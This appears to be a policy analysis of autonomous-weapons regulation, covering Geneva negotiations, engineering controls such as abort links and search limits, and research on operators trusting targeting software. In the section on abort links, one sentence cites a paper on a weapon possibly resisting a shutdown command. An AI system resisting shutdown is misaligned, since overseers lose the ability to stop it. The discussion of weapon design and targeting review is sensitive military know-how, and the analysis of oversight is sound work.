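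### What the last two days removed

The chair made one of the largest cuts on 3 September, when he removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, covered manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. He suggested that later negotiations might return to the matter. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum, and Brazil said that diluting it further would be untenable.

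More cuts followed the next day. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the cameras were switched off and observers were asked to leave, according to a Washington Post report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed. Neither government responded to its questions. Before the session, the United States had also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries about the draft, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters.

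Other evidence supports most of the Post's account. The revised draft still contained safeguards on reliability on 3 September, when Armenia's delegate welcomed them, but Human Rights Watch found no reference to reliability in the adopted version. Human Rights Watch also confirms that predictability and ethical considerations were removed, and names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on changes. It does not list the requirement for people to review targets among the deletions, so the only evidence here for that deletion is the Post's report. The drafts set no engineering thresholds, so the last column below gives the likely practical consequence of each term.

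| What was cut | Who reports the cut | What it would have required of a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Human Rights Watch; the Post, via IANS | State the conditions in which the weapon behaves as expected, and test it across them |
| Reliability | Human Rights Watch; the Post | Measure how often the weapon fails, and hold each software version to that rate |
| Human review of targets | The Post | Provide a data link, a usable image and enough time to check the target |
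| Ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch; the Post | No particular feature; perhaps a review of lawful but objectionable uses, such as attacking people by profile |
| Explainability and traceability | Human Rights Watch | Record the sensor data and the software's reasons for each engagement |
| Design and development | Human Rights Watch | Apply the limits from the first specification onwards |

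Proving reliability would have taken many trials. If a munition makes no false match in 300 independent trials, its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a false match, and a software change may mean starting again.

The requirement for human review would have had the most drastic effect if it applied to each individual target. The Harpy could not meet it, because nobody sees the radar it finds. A weapon that did meet it would hardly count as autonomous, because people would have chosen each target. On this reading, the clause would have banned the weapons the rest of the text regulates. If it only required people to check the categories of target before launch, it would have added little to the other measures. Delegates had reason to want the wording settled, but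 deleting it gave the states that wanted no such duty the outcome they sought.

The loss of "predictable" seems less serious, because nobody can understand a weapon's anticipated effects without some ability to predict them. Nothing similar makes up for the loss of traceability: the adopted text keeps provisions on responsibility and accountability, but investigators will struggle to apply them without a record of what the sensor detected.

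### The votes and the Review Conference

Support for a treaty grew even as the draft text got shorter. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states in favour of negotiations based on the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this majority could not adopt anything.

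In October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's resolutions in December, and those it adopts are recommendations to states. The Assembly's 2025 resolution reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war, and recognised that new technology might help to protect civilians.

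The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on further work. Most states supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so the conference chose the word "develop".

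During their two additional years, the experts are also to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted the treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate.

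Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this, concluding treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the consent of the largest military powers. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty. Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee in September that moving discussions of autonomous weapons to another forum would be counterproductive.

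### Is existing law enough?

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It also argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that attacks cause. India, Türkiye and the United States also favour relying on existing law. Türkiye added that nothing in the text should restrict legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

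Austria's delegate answered that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation, which could undermine the law they all claim to apply, and saw no use in another round of discussion that did not aim at a treaty. Belgium's delegate argued in March that commanders will have to answer for what these weapons do, and that the companies that make them may have to as well, so both want states to say what is expected. On this account, scientists and defence firms are asking for guidance partly to reduce their own legal risk.

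The UN human rights office says armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The present elements would do little to prevent this even if they became binding. Armenia's delegate regretted on 3 September that the revised draft did not address transfers or the diversion of weapons to other users.

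The two sides agree more about what the law requires than their positions on a treaty suggest. The Red Cross, which wants a treaty, told the group that the need for control over a weapon's effects follows from existing rules, which require attackers to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Opponents' best argument against putting this in a treaty is that words such as "predictable" have no agreed meaning in humanitarian law, so a treaty that used them could create duties of unknown extent.

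That is a good reason to define the words, which a treaty could do. Türkiye's own declaration also weakens the case for relying on existing law. If each "must" applies only to the extent of a state's other obligations, two states can buy the same munition and owe different duties when they review and use it. But making the September text binding would not fix this by itself. Its clauses would still let each government decide the flight time, the area and the acceptable error rate, and the states that have done most to weaken those clauses could stay out.

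### Summits and declarations outside Geneva

Some governments have also made voluntary commitments on military artificial intelligence in general. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a brief call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 states supported a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the summit's document. The United States and China did not.

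The United States launched its own Political Declaration at the 2023 summit and issued a revised version that November. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Israel, Japan and Türkiye, but not Russia or China. *United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the declaration in the context of fears that such systems could misidentify civilians as lawful targets or use disproportionate force.

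The declaration has no enforcement body and does not ban any weapon, but some of its provisions are closer to engineering requirements than anything in the Geneva elements. Under these provisions, states should give each system explicit, well-defined uses, test it for those uses throughout its life, and build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

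## Design features that keep a weapon under control

Engineers can limit an autonomous weapon in several ways. The off switch that the Political Declaration asks for is the easiest for an enemy to defeat.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes limits on the weapon itself, controls on its surroundings (such as exclusion zones and warnings), and ways for a person to supervise it and intervene. At a workshop in June 2019, experts applied combinations of these measures to fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air. No combination suited every case, and the study concluded that most attacks would need all three kinds of measure. These findings are based on expert judgement rather than weapons trials.

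### What the weapon may attack

A target profile can combine heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signals and images. Engineers can narrow it by requiring more of these to match at once, or by raising the score needed for a match. A profile for an air-defence vehicle might require a particular radar signal, the shape of a tracked vehicle and a certain size, so that a lorry with a hot engine does not match.

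The military drawback of a narrow target profile is that the weapon misses targets. For example, an air-defence vehicle can stop matching the profile once its crew switches off the radar or drapes a net over it.

Narrowing the target profile doesn't address changes in an object's legal protection. A lorry that carried shells in the morning may carry refugees in the afternoon and look the same, so Boulanin and colleagues think profiles alone cannot prevent unlawful attacks. An enemy can also exploit a profile, for example by setting up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar. Designers can add a no-strike list that marks schools and hospitals on the weapon's map, but it will omit a clinic that opened yesterday.

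Target profiles work better for equipment than for people. Lundgren and Wood note that machines generally identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they judge whether a person is a combatant. Boulanin and colleagues expect that a weapon aimed at people would always need live human involvement, while one aimed at equipment might not need it in a few narrow circumstances.

### Where, for how long and how often

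Software enforces limits on area and time by comparing the weapon's position with a boundary on a map and its clock with a deadline. A counter stops the weapon after a set number of strikes. A gun needs this counter, but a loitering munition with one warhead does not, because it can strike only once.

A weapon that stays in one place still needs a limit on how long it is active. Landmines do not move, but they remain active long after the people who laid them have left. Armies tried to compensate with fences and warning signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough.

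Tight limits on the area a weapon may search require recent information about the target's location. A lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of 1 square kilometre about a minute after its last sighting, and anywhere in 25 square kilometres after less than six minutes. An army that cannot get a munition there that quickly has to allow a larger area or accept that many munitions will find nothing. A strike limit has a different drawback, since it might make a ship's gun stop firing while missiles are still arriving.

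An area limit also depends on the weapon's navigation. If the enemy falsifies satellite signals, the weapon may cross the boundary while its software still places it inside. A time limit relies on a clock, which is harder to disturb. A strike limit caps the damage but does not make the first strike more accurate, and a limit on each munition does not cap the combined damage from a hundred of them.

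### How the search area changes the risk

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the area can matter. A munition is searching for a military lorry. Before finding it, the munition meets *N* civilian vehicles and wrongly matches each with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that it passes all of them without a false match is (1 − *p*) to the power *N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore:

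P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that *p* is 1 per cent and that there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre.

| Area searched | Civilian vehicles met | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 2 | 2% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 10% |
| 25 km² | 50 | 39% |
| 100 km² | 200 | 87% |

Better recognition software would also reduce the risk. But to make a search of 25 square kilometres as safe as a search of one, engineers would have to cut *p* to about 0.04 per cent, and testers would need some 7,400 trials without a false match to confirm this at 95 per cent confidence. The launch officer can achieve the same reduction in risk by drawing a smaller box on the map, if the target's position is known well enough.

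The risk depends on the number of vehicles, and a larger area increases it only because it usually contains more of them. In a desert with one civilian vehicle per 100 square kilometres, a munition could search 400 square kilometres and encounter only four, which gives a risk of about 4 per cent.

These figures assume that the munition meets every civilian vehicle in the area before it reaches its target. If it is equally likely to meet the target at any point among those vehicles, the average risk for 25 square kilometres falls to about 21 per cent. If the target has already driven away, the full 39 per cent applies, so out-of-date intelligence endangers civilians as well as wasting munitions.

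The assumption of independent errors is the least realistic, because software tends to repeat the same mistake in the same conditions. Suppose it makes no false matches on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth, when snow covers the vehicles, it has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly matching each one. The average error rate is still 1 per cent. Averaged over all days, the risk of searching 25 square kilometres falls from 39 per cent to about 10 per cent, but on a snowy day it is above 99 per cent for every munition launched. An officer deciding whether to launch needs the error rate for the conditions that day, because the average can be badly misleading.

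When traffic is moving, a munition can encounter many vehicles even in a small area. Suppose a road through the box of 1 square kilometre carries 120 vehicles an hour. If errors are again independent, a munition that circles for five minutes meets ten more vehicles, which raises the risk from 2 to about 11 per cent. After half an hour the risk is about 46 per cent, higher than for a quick search of 25 square kilometres. A parked car can also count more than once if the munition examines it from a new angle on each circuit. A small box therefore needs a short time limit too. Boulanin and colleagues similarly want weapons that operate for long periods to have narrower profiles and tighter boundaries.

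### Asking the operator

A weapon with operator confirmation does not fire until a person approves the specific target, even if it could act alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive indicated in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. If confirmation depends on a software setting or a standing order, someone can remove it without changing the hardware.

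Confirmation takes time and people. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, whose research on robots Boulanin and colleagues cite, recommend one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Under this rule, four drones with one payload each need nine people, and a hundred such drones need 201. Anduril, by contrast, advertises teams of drones under a single operator. An army that buys swarms to reduce staffing is unlikely to follow this rule, so it will have to rely more on other controls.

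Human control usually fails because approval becomes a formality. Boulanin and colleagues say that a weapon whose operator merely rubber-stamps its choices is in effect an autonomous weapon presented as a remote-controlled one.

A better display can help operators keep a weapon under control. The operator who approved the strike on the ambulance saw a cropped picture and a score of 0.94. A more useful display would show the whole scene, the age of the picture, the features that produced the match and any other kind of vehicle that fits nearly as well. It would also show how often similar scores had proved correct in similar conditions, because a score of 0.94 does not by itself mean that the software is right 94% of the time. Boulanin and colleagues collected advice from research on human–robot interaction, including using colour to show how accurate information is and not making operators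 steer the machine.

Such a display needs more radio capacity than a cropped still, and the operator may not have the seconds needed to read it. It can also convey false certainty if the developers measured accuracy in a different place. How much operators use the evidence in front of them is a separate question that has to be tested in experiments.

### Calling off the attack

An abort link lets a person stop an attack if circumstances change, for instance if a soldier surrenders or a family appears beside the target. It works only if the person learns of the change in time. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay between an operator's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. Suppose the image takes one second to reach the operator, the operator takes three to react, and the command takes one to reach the weapon. A munition diving at 100 metres a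 second covers 500 metres in those five seconds, so the operator cannot stop it in response to a change that becomes visible during the last 500 metres. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this as one of the special risks of defence, where a military system may act faster than a commander can intervene.

A communications link that lets an operator abort an attack has a military drawback, because an enemy can locate a transmitter. The link also needs encryption and authentication, or the enemy could send the abort command.

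*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises the possibility of a weapon resisting a shutdown command. If so, a successful ground test of the abort function would not prove that the function works in an attack. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the command its own simple circuit, which disarms the warhead and which the targeting software cannot alter.

### When jamming cuts the link

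In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe the radio link as the critical weakness of today's drones. Most drones crash or drift off course without it. If a weapon is allowed to strike only while it has a link, an enemy with a strong enough jammer can prevent every strike.

Designers have responded to lost links by moving tasks onto the weapon itself. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target after losing the link, but only one that the operator had already selected. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal.

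Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds and attacks targets without an operator, but the evidence is uncertain. Just Security relies partly on Ukrainian intelligence. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from beginning to end and that Russia has come closest, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Removing the radio from a weapon that can finish its mission alone also removes the operator's ability to abort the attack. Designers may still want to remove it because it adds weight and cost, uses power and can give away the weapon's position. Jamming is a good reason not to depend on a radio link, but a weaker reason to have none. A weapon can carry a receiver that never transmits, which lets its operator call off the attack if a signal gets through. In their scoring of cyber weapons, Nayak and colleagues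 give such an unreliable abort path half marks rather than zero.

Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it receives no signal. Boulanin and colleagues use "fail-safe" for a weapon that stops, returns to a set area or destroys itself. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses the term for autonomy that lets the weapon complete its mission when jamming interrupts human control. A developer could therefore meet a requirement for a "fail-safe" with either design unless the requirement specifies the behaviour.

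The cautious defaults for a drone that loses its signal all have drawbacks. A drone that flies home may lead the enemy to its crew, one that circles until the signal returns drains its battery, and one that destroys itself may drop debris on a town. A compromise is to let the weapon strike only the object its operator marked, and make it break off if it loses sight of that object. This preserves most of the military benefit, though the software may still confuse the marked vehicle with a similar one beside it.

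A group of targets is harder to handle. Just Security describes a drone swarm launched at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the Pentagon's definitions do not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, the tanks could be anywhere within more than 300 square kilometres. Letting the swarm search all of it would turn a strike on a known group into the kind of wide search that produced the highest risks in the calculation above.

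A self-deactivation mechanism uses a timer or sensor to disarm or destroy a weapon that has exceeded its limits, malfunctioned or found no target. Some autonomous weapons already have one. An army that uses the mechanism loses munitions it might have recovered, and an enemy who discovers the timer's setting can wait until it runs out. The mechanism can also fail. If it fails 1 per cent of the time, 10,000 munitions that find no target will leave about 100 live warheads on the ground.

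| Control | After the link is lost |
|---|---|
| Target profile | Works, but nobody can correct it |
| Area limit | Works if the weapon can navigate without satellite signals |
| Time limit | Works from the onboard clock |
| Strike limit | Works for each weapon, but a group cannot keep a shared count |
| Operator confirmation | Unavailable; the default decides whether the weapon may still strike |
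| Abort link | Unavailable until a signal gets through |
| Display | Shows only the last data received |
| Default behaviour | Takes effect |
| Self-deactivation | Works if an onboard clock or sensor triggers it |

The controls that still work when the communications link is jammed all depend on choices people made before launch, so they cannot respond to events nobody foresaw. Boulanin and colleagues observe that where no enemy interferes, users can supervise a weapon lightly while it travels and closely once it is armed and searching. An enemy has most reason to jam near the target, where close supervision matters most. An army that expects jamming therefore needs stricter limits on targets, area and duration than one that can rely on its link.

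### Keeping a record

A log helps investigators find out why a weapon struck the wrong object, and engineers can use it to correct the target profile before the next attack. It has no effect on the attack it records. Since the Geneva text no longer mentions traceability, states that want logs will have to set that requirement themselves.

A useful log contains the software version, the target profile, the limits set at launch, the sensor data behind each match, the state of the link and every command. To make tampering detectable, the software can give each entry a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Changing an entry changes its fingerprint, so the later fingerprints no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every fingerprint, so a separate office needs to keep a copy of the latest one.

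Designers have to encrypt the log because an enemy who captures it may learn what the weapon looks for. A more basic problem is that a munition usually destroys its memory when it explodes, and jamming can prevent it from sending the data beforehand. The launch station will still have the settings, but not what the sensor detected in the last minutes. Intact fingerprints also do not prove that the sensor was right or recorded everything.

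### Software as the weapon

Bondar and Mande argue that controls centred on the munition will soon be misplaced. People still apply the Pentagon directive's definition of autonomous weapons to the drone or the missile, but software that commands many drones can combine sensor reports, choose targets and assign a drone to each. If it does so without a person's approval, it also meets that definition. They would therefore count as an autonomous weapon any software agent that can select and engage targets without a person's approval, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. They also want the United States to build such software faster, under government ownership and with systematic evaluation.

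Armed forces are giving software a larger role in military operations. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine coordinates its drones through battlefield software called Delta. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new version covers future systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions while people monitor it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's software does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

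The argument is sound for software that can launch an attack without approval. Lundgren and Wood point out that NATO's glossary defines a weapon system to include the related equipment, services and personnel, so it is reasonable to include the software that gives the orders. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include software that only ranks intelligence reports, and perhaps some that schedules fuel deliveries, and it would erase the distinction between decision support and an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood avoid this by specifying which functions a system performs by itself. Officials could then apply the strictest rules to software that assigns weapons to targets, and watch for cases where human approval has become a formality.

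The search-area calculation shows that controls on each munition alone do not limit the combined risk from many munitions. Suppose command software sends out forty munitions, each with a narrow profile, a box of 1 square kilometre, a single strike and a 2 per cent risk of a false match. If the boxes do not overlap, they cover 40 square kilometres and 80 civilian vehicles in total. The risk that at least one munition makes a false match is about 55 per cent, even though every munition stays within its limits. Only the command software, or the people supervising it, can limit the total area and the total number of strikes.

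Some of the other controls also fit naturally in the command software. Designers can require a person's approval before the software assigns a munition, restrict who may change the target profiles, and keep logs on a computer that is not destroyed with the munition. An operator who notices an error can stop all further launches at once. Centralizing control also makes mistakes more dangerous, since one faulty profile can reach every munition within minutes. The software cannot recall a munition that has flown beyond radio contact, so each munition still needs its own boundary, timer and default behaviour.

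A Just Security contributor would rather clarify the Pentagon's existing definitions than overhaul them, but also expects that rules written for single weapons will be hard to apply to networks of weapons. The question is somewhat urgent because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive.

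## Whether human operators catch a machine's mistakes

Human approval of an attack protects people only if the person approving it notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output despite good evidence that the machine does better than its user.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

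The computers of an American Patriot air-defence battery track and classify objects in the sky and display them to operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The object was a British Tornado returning to base. The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

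Before firing, the crew checked the target by sending an electronic "identification friend or foe" query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The British inquiry concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the airmen did not know about it. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's own communications set was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The crew could still have waited, and the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if the missile had been real, the delay could have been fatal.

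The inquiry named eight contributing factors, most in place before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, so a descending Tornado met them. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had paid little attention to false alarms. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had followed its rules and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined.

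On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, FlightGlobal reported. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to this war. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

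At that ratio, even a rare error can produce a large share of the alarms. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, or nearly a third of the total. At one flight in 1,000, over four-fifths of the alarms would have been false. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British.

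The Tornado case is only partly an example of automation bias. The Patriot crew did trust the machine too much, but they had been trained to, and they had almost nothing to compare the symbol with. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. More control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew would still have had only a minute to decide and would have lacked the same information.

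### What nine thousand civilians did

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to a machine's advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which part of the picture was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft.

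In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The other rounds had no advice, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of artificial intelligence. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated it at 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. People who had done well when practising also changed their answers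 less often.

Changing an answer could be right, because half of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. Somebody who can barely do a task has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The experiment therefore measures how much people rely on advice, but it is weaker evidence of whether a competent operator would miss an error.

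### Soldiers and cadets

Three more recent experiments used military participants, and none of them found the widespread deference that critics of military AI expect.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when counting only rounds with wrong advice and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

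Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. Each cadet played five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with an algorithm's advice. That makes about 519 rounds with advice across all cadets, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and changed nothing would then count as having rejected correct advice.

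The cadets' lower error rate is more convincing, but the reason for it is unclear. They had training in warfare and AI, but they had also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets responded sensibly to information about testing, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The description made little difference to the civilians in the comparison group.

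*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested operators in conditions closer to real targeting. In its two studies, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky, who did this work with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

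This comparison shows whom the participants preferred to believe, but a person can distrust software and still not notice which of its recommendations are wrong. Participants might also have trusted the human officers too much. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) raised the further problem that people may be more careful when they know researchers are studying them.

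*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee controlled a simulated remote gun and watched twelve filmed clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops with, for example, a rifle or a camera. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to whether the trainees made the right decision. The researchers think the trainees trusted their own eyes. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

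Research outside the armed forces shows a similar pattern. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers thirteen studies that looked for automation bias, of which nine found it and four did not. Many of the nine paid online workers to do tasks they knew little about. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic versions of their own work.

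These results should not be applied directly to a targeting cell. The aircraft advice was wrong half the time, and no army would knowingly field software that inaccurate. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully. None of the three military experiments reproduced those conditions or the fatigue of approving targets for weeks.

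### Reports from Gaza and Iran

Two wars have produced reports about how people review a machine's targets in practice. Both concern decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons.

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One officer, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, said that they spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The magazine's sources also said that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were not militants, and that the human check often amounted to confirming that the target was a man, which could not show whether the software had picked the wrong man.

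The Israeli army denied this account. It said at the time that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify terrorists, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers, also says that in the Israeli army only a commander can make the final decision to use force. This is compatible with the officers' testimony, since a commander can make that decision in 20 seconds.

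Kahn and colleagues think the reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. They rely on a later Washington Post investigation and attribute the system's results to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. Both explanations could be true, because commanders might accept a low score and also leave little time to check it. Nobody outside the army has published the records that would settle the matter.

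Reviewers also cannot prevent deaths that their superiors have decided to accept, however carefully they check identities. In 2014 the Israeli army accepted one civilian death to kill a senior militant, a former legal adviser told the Washington Post in a report carried by the NZ Herald. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers, said the army accepted about 15 for a junior militant in the Gaza war. The army says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) argues that some deaths that look like errors may be reckless or intentional.

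Even less is known about the war against Iran in 2026. American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom. Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

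A single team reviewing a thousand targets in a day would have had 86 seconds for each, hardly enough to check anything, but twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour. The Post's figure therefore does not show whether the review was careful. Glavcom also does not report how many of the targets were wrong, how many the Americans attacked, or whether the software found new targets or sorted ones that analysts already knew.

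Careful review may become harder as a war goes on. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) cites a former senior military official who said that after about two weeks an army starts to exhaust its prepared list of targets, and commanders demand new ones quickly. Software can meet that demand much faster than analysts can. GRIP (2025), a Belgian peace research institute, says that Israel's Habsora system produced up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts had found about 50 a year.

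### How many errors remain

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If a reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors, 70 wrong targets remain. Even if the reviewer never rejects a correct target, about 7 per cent of the approved list is still wrong, compared with 10 per cent before the review.

Three things have to happen for a review to stop a wrong strike. The information available to the reviewer has to contain some sign of the error, the reviewer has to notice it, and the objection has to be allowed to stop the strike. If *v*, *n* and *r* are the chances of each, given the one before, then the number of errors left is:

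100 × (1 − *v* × *n* × *r*)

The figures below are invented. In the first row, half of the errors are visible in the information the reviewer has, the reviewer notices 60 per cent of those, and every objection stops a strike.

| Conditions of review | *v* | *n* | *r* | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 70 |
| Only seconds for each target | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 90 |
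| Ample time | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 55 |
| An independent source | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 46 |
| Superiors overrule half of the objections | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 85 |
| Ample time and an independent source | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 19 |
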